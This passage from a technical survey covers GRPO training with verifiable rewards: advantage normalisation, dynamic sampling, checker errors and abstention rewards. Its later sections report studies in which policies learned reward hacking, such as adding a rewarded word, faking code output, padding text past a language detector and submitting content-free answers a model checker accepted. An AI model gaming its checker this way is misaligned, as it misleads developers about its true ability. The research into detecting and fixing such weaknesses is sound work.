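where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to keep the formula defined at 0 and 1.) For a reference model at 25% and $\beta=1$, the success rate is 77% after one round and 78% after two, and it settles at about 81%. The codings no longer matter here, since standardising has already removed them.

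A success rate that the formula maps to itself, like this 81%, is a fixed point. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the reference model's success rate when that rate is neither 0 nor 1. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches a fixed point. Mroueh shows convergence for starting points near a fixed point and a large enough $\beta$, but in one numerical example, which started at 0.1% with $\beta=5$, the success rate never settled. If the reference model never solves a problem, the formula keeps the success rate on that problem at zero.

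In an experiment on GSM8K, a 500-million-parameter Qwen model's average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate climbed quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved where it started at zero. These patterns fit the theory. But at the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in the run, the formula predicts a final rate near 100% on any question that the reference model solves even occasionally, and the trained model moved towards these predictions but stopped short. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical error. The idealised version leaves out both this error and GRPO's clip.

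### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. Under GRPO, the policy therefore learns nothing from that group, whichever values the checker assigns. Raw +1/−1 rewards, used without subtracting the mean, would instead lower the probability of all eight responses in an all-wrong group.

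Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of $N$ responses contains both right and wrong answers:

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

For groups of eight answers, the chance of a useful group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 90% at 25%, 34% at 5% and 8% at 1%. The chance is also 8% when the policy solves a problem 99% of the time. Problems therefore contribute to training less often as the policy masters them.

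*DAPO* reports that the share of groups with only correct responses kept rising during training, which left fewer useful problems in each batch and made the gradient noisier. To fix this, it uses dynamic sampling. The system keeps drawing problems and sampling 16 responses to each, discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong, until it has a full batch of 512 mixed groups. This requires more responses, but the extra ones need not slow generation much, because the longest responses tend to determine how long it takes. The run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it.

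Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes that *DAPO* made to GRPO. The table gives the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME 2024 competition, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated responses left out of the update | 36 |
| + higher upper limit for the clip | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
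| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

*DAPO* raised the upper clip limit from the usual 20% to 28%, which helps unlikely tokens. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it is clipped, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each response first, so a token in a long response counts for less. Weighting all tokens equally corrects this.

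Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points. But each row of the table includes all the changes above it, so the table doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would have added to plain GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points is between two and three problems.

Discarding groups also wastes data, and more of it as models improve. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two small Qwen models on 4,300 problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight responses. Standard GRPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for the smaller model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the larger one. They then prompted the policy to write wrong solutions and put two of these in each group of eight. If the other six are right, each right response gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training with these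 groups raised the scores to 31.5 and 41.2, or 9.0% and 6.4% above standard GRPO.

The text of the wrong solutions seems to matter, in addition to the nonzero advantages they create. A comparison experiment added two or three imaginary zero rewards to each group, which gives every right answer a positive advantage without any wrong text for training to make less likely. This helped the smaller model somewhat, but the larger one did worse than with standard GRPO.

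### The bias in the groups that remain

The mixed groups are not a representative sample. If a problem has a true success rate of 5% and the groups have eight answers each, the average share of right answers is 5% over all groups but about 15% over mixed groups, because every mixed group contains at least one right answer. The baseline is therefore too high in the groups from which the policy learns. With mean subtraction alone, a wrong answer in these groups gets −0.15 on average instead of the −0.05 it would get with the true success rate as the baseline, and a right answer gets 0.83 instead of 0.95.

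Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that right answers get too small an advantage on every problem with a success rate below 50%, and that wrong answers get too small a penalty above 50%. Standardising doesn't remove this error. By Mroueh's formula, a right answer to a problem with a 5% success rate should have an advantage of 4.36, but no response in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. Yang, Chen and colleagues correct for the error with a weight that strengthens the signal from hard problems, and they report gains on five mathematics benchmarks.

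With mean subtraction, however, the bias changes only the size of the expected update on any one problem. The update still points in the direction that raises the success rate on that problem fastest, because a group that is all right or all wrong contributes nothing whether or not the system discards it. The shortfall for right answers in the example also has a simpler cause. Each response counts towards its own baseline, which multiplies the 0.95 by 7/8. Leave-one-out REINFORCE avoids this. The reported gains may therefore owe as much to the extra attention to hard problems as to the removal of an error.

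### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, developers can train on correct responses alone or incorrect responses alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They sampled eight responses to each problem and updated the policy only on the correct ones, with a reward of +1, or only on the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1. They had to switch off standardisation because it would have turned a set of identical rewards into zeros. They also left out the KL penalty for these runs and found that this worked better.

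The metric is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is the share of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts, so it falls if training makes the responses too similar. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had already trained heavily on mathematics.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
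|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| +1 half only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| −1 half only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| +0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone, with no reward for right answers, produced nearly all of the gain in Pass@1. It also kept Pass@256 at least as high as before training. Training on right answers alone raised Pass@1 too, but lowered Pass@256 on both tests. The MATH figures are stronger evidence because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 43.3% and 53.3% is three problems.

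The two halves differed more for Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode that writes long reasoning and a non-thinking mode that doesn't. Zhu and colleagues trained the model in non-thinking mode. Training with the −1 half alone raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to the thinking mode's 94.5, while training with the +1 half did not improve it.

Their explanation starts with single tokens. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. For a sampled token $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, the policy gradient with a reward of +1 changes $y$'s logit in proportion to $1-\pi_y$ and every other token's logit in proportion to $-\pi_v$, where $\pi_v$ is that token's probability. With a reward of −1, all the signs flip. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of $\pi_y$, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.)

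Suppose the next token could be "6" with probability 0.5, "7" with 0.3 or "2" with 0.2, and that only "7" and "2" can lead to a right answer. If the policy samples "7" and gets +1, the logits change in proportion to −0.5 for "6", +0.7 for "7" and −0.2 for "2", so the update also lowers the logit of "2", which is a good option. If the policy samples "6" and gets −1, the changes are proportional to −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, so the logits of both good options rise, with a larger increase for "7" because it was more likely.

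Training on wrong answers also protects what the model already does well in two ways. When a token with a probability close to 1, such as an obvious piece of grammar, appears in a wrong response, its probability hardly changes because $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero. And if the policy always solves a problem, there are no wrong answers to train on, so that problem produces no update.

Training on only the right answers amounts to a 1/0 reward with no baseline, and training on only the wrong ones amounts to a 0/−1 reward. The difference in results is still surprising, because the argument about expected gradients implies that both should push the policy in the same direction on average. The results probably differ because each update uses only eight of the many possible responses. Training on right answers makes the sampled ones more likely and all other responses less likely, so the next batch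 is more likely to contain the same ones. This happens even on a problem the policy always solves, where the expected gradient is zero but each batch still pulls the policy towards the responses it contains. The expected gradients are also only approximately equal in these runs, which took several clipped steps on each batch.

Zhu and colleagues propose the compromise in the last row of the table, which gives a reward of +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It matched the best Pass@1 on MATH and had the best Pass@256 on AIME 2025. Training with only the −1 half made the model noticeably worse when it continued for hundreds of steps, and the compromise avoided this. These values work only without GRPO's standardisation, which would turn +0.1 and −1 into the same advantages as any other pair.

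### A test on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided training on three models, with DAPO's problems and 300 steps. The outcome depended heavily on the model:

| Starting model | +1 half only | −1 half only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improves, but less than with both halves | improves, but less than with both halves |
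| Qwen3-8B-Base | guesses the answer without reasoning | produces garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | gets worse | gets worse |

Even on the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, training with only the −1 reward only matched the Pass@32 of full DAPO training. The strong claim that a model can learn to reason well from its wrong answers alone therefore seems to hold only for certain models and for limited training. Given the token-level analysis, the garbled text is to be expected over a longer run, because each penalty moves probability away from what the model was likely to write and nothing moves it back towards text that works.

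There is better evidence for the weaker claim that wrong answers should count for more than right ones. Tang and colleagues used the +0.1/−1 method as a baseline, and on all three models it averaged about 1 point higher than DAPO over five benchmarks. When training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by factors from 0.2 to 5. Doubling the weight of right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones, so the ratio of the weights mattered but their absolute size hardly did. Validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Giving right answers more weight made the training reward rise faster and made responses shorter and less varied.

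Plyusov and colleagues keep both halves but reduce the weight of problems that the policy already solves often. They are concerned that a group of sampled answers may miss some of the possible right answers. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and a tenth of its right answers use an unusual method. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the policy, but has no example of the unusual method is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. An update from a group of eight, a common size, is therefore quite likely to strengthen the usual method and weaken the unusual one.

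To limit this, Plyusov and colleagues multiply all of a group's advantages by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the group's share of right answers and $\gamma$ sets how strong the reduction is. With groups of eight on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average Pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1 to 70.3 under GRPO and from 69.3 to 72.5 under DAPO. They report that Pass@1 stayed the same or improved.

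### A tiny cost in a group of right answers

Standardising rewards removes their scale, so a trivial difference can become a large one. Suppose a recipe adds DAPO's length penalty to the reward, and all twelve responses in a group are correct. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Eleven responses are shorter than that, and one is a single token over. Its penalty is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024.

Call this cost $c$. The mean falls by $c/12$, so the long response is $11c/12$ below it. The standard deviation is $c\sqrt{11}/12$. The advantage of the long response is then

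$$\frac{-11c/12}{c\sqrt{11}/12}=-\sqrt{11}\approx-3.32$$

and each of the others gets +0.30. The cost cancels, so a penalty of 0.5 would have given the same result. (Libraries that divide by 11 instead of 12 when they compute the variance get −3.18.) A right answer that is one token too long therefore gets a stronger push down than a wrong answer in an evenly split group, which gets −1. Without the penalty, the group would have had no effect at all.

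DAPO itself avoids this case because its dynamic sampling filters groups by correctness and discards this one. A filter that only checked whether the rewards differed would keep it.

Another solution is to use one scale for the whole batch. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ViRA*, for models that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in. They subtract a baseline within each group, then divide all the advantages in the batch by their root mean square, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. If that root mean square were 0.4, the response with the extra token would get an advantage of about −0.0006. They chose a batch-wide scale because a separate scale for each group would cancel a weight that their method puts on each group. The drawback is that a batch-wide scale loses the extra weight that GRPO puts on very hard and very easy problems.

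## When the answer check is wrong

An answer checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

Suppose a problem asks for 3/4 + 1/2 and the response ends with "5/4." A checker that compares strings without removing the full stop won't match this to the stored "5/4", so the right answer gets −1. A checker can also reward a wrong answer. If a problem asks for 73 × 137, which is 10,001, and the response says 10,000, a checker that tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000 gives it +1.

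Either mistake reverses the sign of the update for that response. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of eight responses, two of which are correct.

| | No mistake | One right answer rejected | One wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored correctly | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Wrong answers scored correctly | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| The misjudged response | | −0.38 | +1.29 |

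On a hard problem like this one, the false positive does more damage. Training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones, but only weakly discourages the rejected right answer. On an easy problem, a false negative does more damage. If all eight responses are right and the checker rejects one, that response gets −2.65, although the group should have had no effect.

### An audit of four checkers

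To measure false negatives, someone normally has to decide which of the rejected answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36. Every variant is still right, so every rejection is a false negative. Changes that do alter the value, such as adding 1, test for false positives in the same way.

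The audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of the Math-Verify library. The third was the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath's code, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then computer algebra. Xin counted a rejection as a failure only if the checker is supposed to handle that form of answer.

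| Checker | Equivalent variants accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

The cascade never rejected an equivalent variant. In the other 12.7% of cases, it crashed or otherwise gave no verdict. If the policy gets no reward in such a case, the effect on it is the same as a rejection, but a developer needs to know whether to fix the parser or the comparison.

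The share for whitespace and punctuation partly reflects the design of the audit, because about half of the variants tested with the default Math-Verify setting changed only whitespace or punctuation. But that checker also rejected 37% of these variants, compared with less than 3% of the others. Many of these rejections should be easy to prevent, for example by removing a trailing full stop.

The false positives came from the cascade's tolerance of one part in 10,000. The cascade accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The average acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16%, does not show this threshold. The other three checkers accepted no off-by-one answers.

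Xin ran no training, so the audit doesn't show how much these errors would affect a policy. Real responses don't contain the variants in these proportions, so the 53.8% doesn't estimate the share of right answers a training run would keep. The reference answers also included 2,000 synthetic ones. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade did slightly better than the string normaliser.

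### Random error shrinks the signal

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The expected gap between them is therefore

$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b$$

instead of 1. If the policy's success rate is $p$, the average reward is $a+(1-a-b)p$. Subtracting it gives expected advantages of

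$$(1-a-b)(1-p)\ \text{ for a right answer},\qquad -(1-a-b)\,p\ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

These are the advantages under a perfect checker, multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ and a success rate of 25%, a right answer gets 0.525 instead of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.175 instead of −0.25. The average update points the same way but is 30% smaller, so training needs more steps to make the same progress. If $a+b$ is 1, a right answer is no more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, and the average update is zero. If $a+b$ is greater than 1, training favours wrong answers.

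This argument assumes that errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO under this assumption in *Rate or Fate?* and predicted that noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point, as long as $1-a-b$ is positive. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

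| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $1-a-b$ | Solved after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The order of the results fits the theory. Rad and colleagues stopped every run after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

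GRPO's standardisation probably explains why two rows with the same $1-a-b$ have different results. For a problem with a 12.8% success rate, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. Many false positives make rewards vary more for reasons unrelated to correctness, and dividing by this larger spread weakens the signal further.

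Noise can also change where training ends if there is a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extend Mroueh's formula for the success rate to noisy rewards and prove that the rate then settles at a lower level. In the earlier example, where the reference model's success rate was 25% and $\beta=1$, the rate settled at about 81%. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, it settles at about 57%. At $\beta=0.04$, the formula gives close to 100% in both cases, so this effect matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

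The effect of checking errors also depends on which errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, each error inverted the test results for a whole group of responses. This reverses every advantage in the group, so an error rate of 10% multiplies the average update by 0.8. At error rates up to 20%, the average test score was within 1 point of the error-free run's 89.0, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. However, these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

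Flipping results separately for each response did more harm than whole-group errors. At a rate of 10%, the best score during training was 86.4 with separate flips, 89.1 with whole-group errors and 90.0 with clean training. The average reward for each response is the same under both kinds of error, but separate flips change which responses stand out within a group. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs with separate flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

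### Errors that a policy can learn to use

Real checkers make systematic errors. A checker that rejects "5/4." because of the full stop will do so every time, and one that accepts 10,000 when the correct answer is 10,001 will always accept it. These errors depend on some property of the response. As training changes the policy, that property can become more or less common, and the error rate changes with it.

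Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors of this kind to a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested each model on 500 new sums.

| Checker used in training | Qwen, Pass@1 | OLMo, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
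| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. With systematic false negatives, the policy first stopped using the marker that led to rejections, then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. The same happened in a more extreme test where the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its responses until the language detector no longer classified them as English. However, the random false negatives left OLMo 13.5 points behind, so a delay can still hurt performance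 when the number of training steps is fixed.

Accepting answers within 10% of the correct one led to a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, which left hardly any groups with mixed rewards to learn from. The polite opening word also led to a plateau. The policy kept its mostly sound working and put the word in front. The programming word led to collapse, with the policy writing something that looked like code and making up the output.

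Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by asking how well responses with the rewarded feature do under a perfect checker. For a feature $t$, they average the true advantage $A^*$ over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain it:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

They then trained 51 OLMo models, each with a different three-token phrase that the checker always accepted. A positive $C(t)$ generally led to a plateau. When $C(t)$ was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was at the start. One phrase with a $C(t)$ of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses, and the final success rate was 2%. Another, with a $C(t)$ of −0.14, appeared in only 5.9%. The model stopped using it and reached a success rate of 89%.

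A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training with it will work. One experiment halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those above or only those below the right answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, presumably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

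The planted errors are simpler than those of a real checker, and adding decimals is a narrow task. But the pattern was the same across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It also fits the findings of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

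This explains some results that seem to conflict. In one experiment in the review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Other researchers replaced the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, and scores fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, with a drop of 9.8 points when all the labels were wrong. The errors in the first experiment were random with respect to the response, while the wrong reference answers rewarded particular mistakes that the model already tended to make.

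The review also found that the tolerance for random noise has limits. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is hard to say how typical Qwen's resilience is.

### Rules and models as checkers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They typically missed equivalent answers in a different form, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes", or $0.5\pi$ for 90° in a geometry problem. They rejected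 more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

A language model can recognise many of these equivalences, but it also accepts more wrong answers. On one set of competition problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. The value of $1-a-b$ is therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. Learned checkers aren't always more lenient than rules, though. One learned reward model in the review accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and rules that test only a proxy for correctness can accept many wrong answers.

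Training a model to check answers improves its accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, had experts label responses to about 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Specialised checkers were the most accurate, with one reaching 96.5% in chemistry, but they rejected some correct answers expressed in a different form. General-purpose models, especially larger ones, accepted more of these answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

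These tests use a fixed set of responses. Once a policy trains against a checker, its responses change, and the checker's accuracy on the old ones may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Huang and colleagues showed this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several combined checkers, in which a language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected.

| Checker | Best average over six mathematics benchmarks |
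|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning had made the small model a better checker on the fixed test. It recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often right. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward from this checker rose sharply while accuracy, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell and then collapsed. The policy had learned to submit content-free text that the checker accepted.

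The untrained model had similar weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it directly with meaningless answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find these weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might find them. Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem, since a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted such answers 12% of the time on average.

The vulnerable checkers were generative, meaning that they wrote out reasoning before giving a verdict. Discriminative checkers, which give the verdict directly, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of meaningless answer. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in the answer can steer written reasoning but has less opportunity to influence a direct verdict. The training evidence comes from only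 one policy and one discriminative checker, but it is a good reason to try this kind first.

A weak checker can also lower a policy's performance without causing it to collapse. When Plesner and colleagues used language models to predict whether code would pass its tests, the policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

### Fixing the checker

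*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested checkers before any training, using responses generated to expose common bugs. A mathematics checker that took the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. For code, a checker that accepted the expected result as printed text passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Checking the function's return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

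These tests are small and synthetic, so a result of zero applies only to the cases that Ray generated. In another of Ray's tests, a stricter open-source checker removed all the false positives and still accepted all 40 right answers, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. With more varied responses, some of the unparsed ones would probably be right answers, so a developer should measure both false positives and false negatives after each change.

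Combining checkers reduces false negatives. Huang and colleagues combined rules with an untrained model, which gained 2.3 points but made training 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi report a faster version called TinyV, which gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added about 6% to the time per step. But the combination also accepts any answer that the second checker wrongly accepts. A more accurate checker doesn't guarantee a better policy either. xVerify, a family of specialised checkers, classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved training by only 0.8 points.

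Fine-tuning a model-based checker on text it has wrongly accepted also helps. In another study in the review that did this, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. However, another search found new text that the fine-tuned checkers still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, the update itself can compensate for them. Let $\tilde r$ be the noisy reward, 1 or 0, and replace it with

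$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}$$

The average reward is then $(1-b-a)/(1-a-b)=1$ for a right answer and $(a-a)/(1-a-b)=0$ for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The correction has to come after GRPO's standardisation, because standardising the corrected rewards would cancel it.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on labelled examples and applied a correction of this kind, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code. Cai and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, used a version that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimated this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model. With real checkers, they gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

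If the error rates are the same for every problem, the correction mostly makes the update larger. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai's version as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction can do more if the error rates differ between problems. It can also do more if there is a KL penalty, because the corrected reward has the right size relative to the penalty. As $a+b$ approaches 1, however, the formula divides by a number close to zero and amplifies the remaining noise.

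No rescaling can correct for an error that the policy has learned to trigger. The correction assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but a policy that has found a weakness in the check writes wrong answers that almost always pass. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against such errors. When the reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes, the version of the correction that uses only the false-negative rate failed even when given the true error rates.

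Occasional access to a perfect checker works better. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered. The collapsing run needed one on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

A perfect checker is rarely available, but a slower, more accurate one may be. Even if it is too expensive to score every response, it can score a sample during training. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. If the training reward rises while accuracy on the sample falls, the policy has probably found a weakness in the checker used for training, and the run should stop until someone fixes that checker.

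## Guessing, abstaining and stated confidence

Even a perfect answer checker rewards a lucky guess. Suppose someone asks a model for a little-known person's birthday, and the model has no information about it. The model can name a date, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or write "I don't know". The rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine which response earns more on average.

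### When a guess pays

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is right. DAPO's rule gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering therefore scores $2p-1$ on average and abstaining scores −1, a difference of $2p$. With rewards of 1 and 0, answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Under both rules, guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365.

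Abstaining can only pay if it earns more than a wrong answer. With +1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0 for abstaining, a guess pays when $2p-1$ is above 0, which means when $p$ is above one half. More generally, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = t/(1-t)$ puts this threshold at a chosen confidence $t$. For $t=0.75$, the penalty is 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

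Rewarding abstention can set the same threshold as penalizing wrong answers. Rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining become 1, 0 and 0.75 after adding 3 to each and dividing by 4. The model should still answer only when its chance of being correct is above 75%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the abstention reward to control how often a model breaks off its reasoning and abstains.

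### Three values in one group

All two-valued rewards give the same advantages in GRPO, but with three values the advantages depend on how the values are spaced. The table shows the advantages for a group with two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions.

| Rewards for right, wrong, abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
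| +1, −1, 0 | +1.44 | −1.12 | +0.16 |
| +1, −3, 0 | +1.11 | −1.26 | +0.52 |

The spacing between rewards has no effect in a group with only two of the three outcomes. If six responses are wrong and two abstain, each abstention gets +1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3. If seven abstain and one answers, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty.

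*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can change the threshold. Once a model rarely answers a question, hardly any group contains more than one answer, so training treats every penalty as if it were 1 and the threshold becomes one half. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model's answers to a question are right 60% of the time. An answer loses 0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. But when it nearly always abstains, the occasional lone answer gets a positive advantage on average, and training pushes the model back towards answering. It ends up giving roughly one answer per group, so how often it answers depends on the group size. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

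### Why binary grading sustains confident errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the guess-or-abstain calculation to explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

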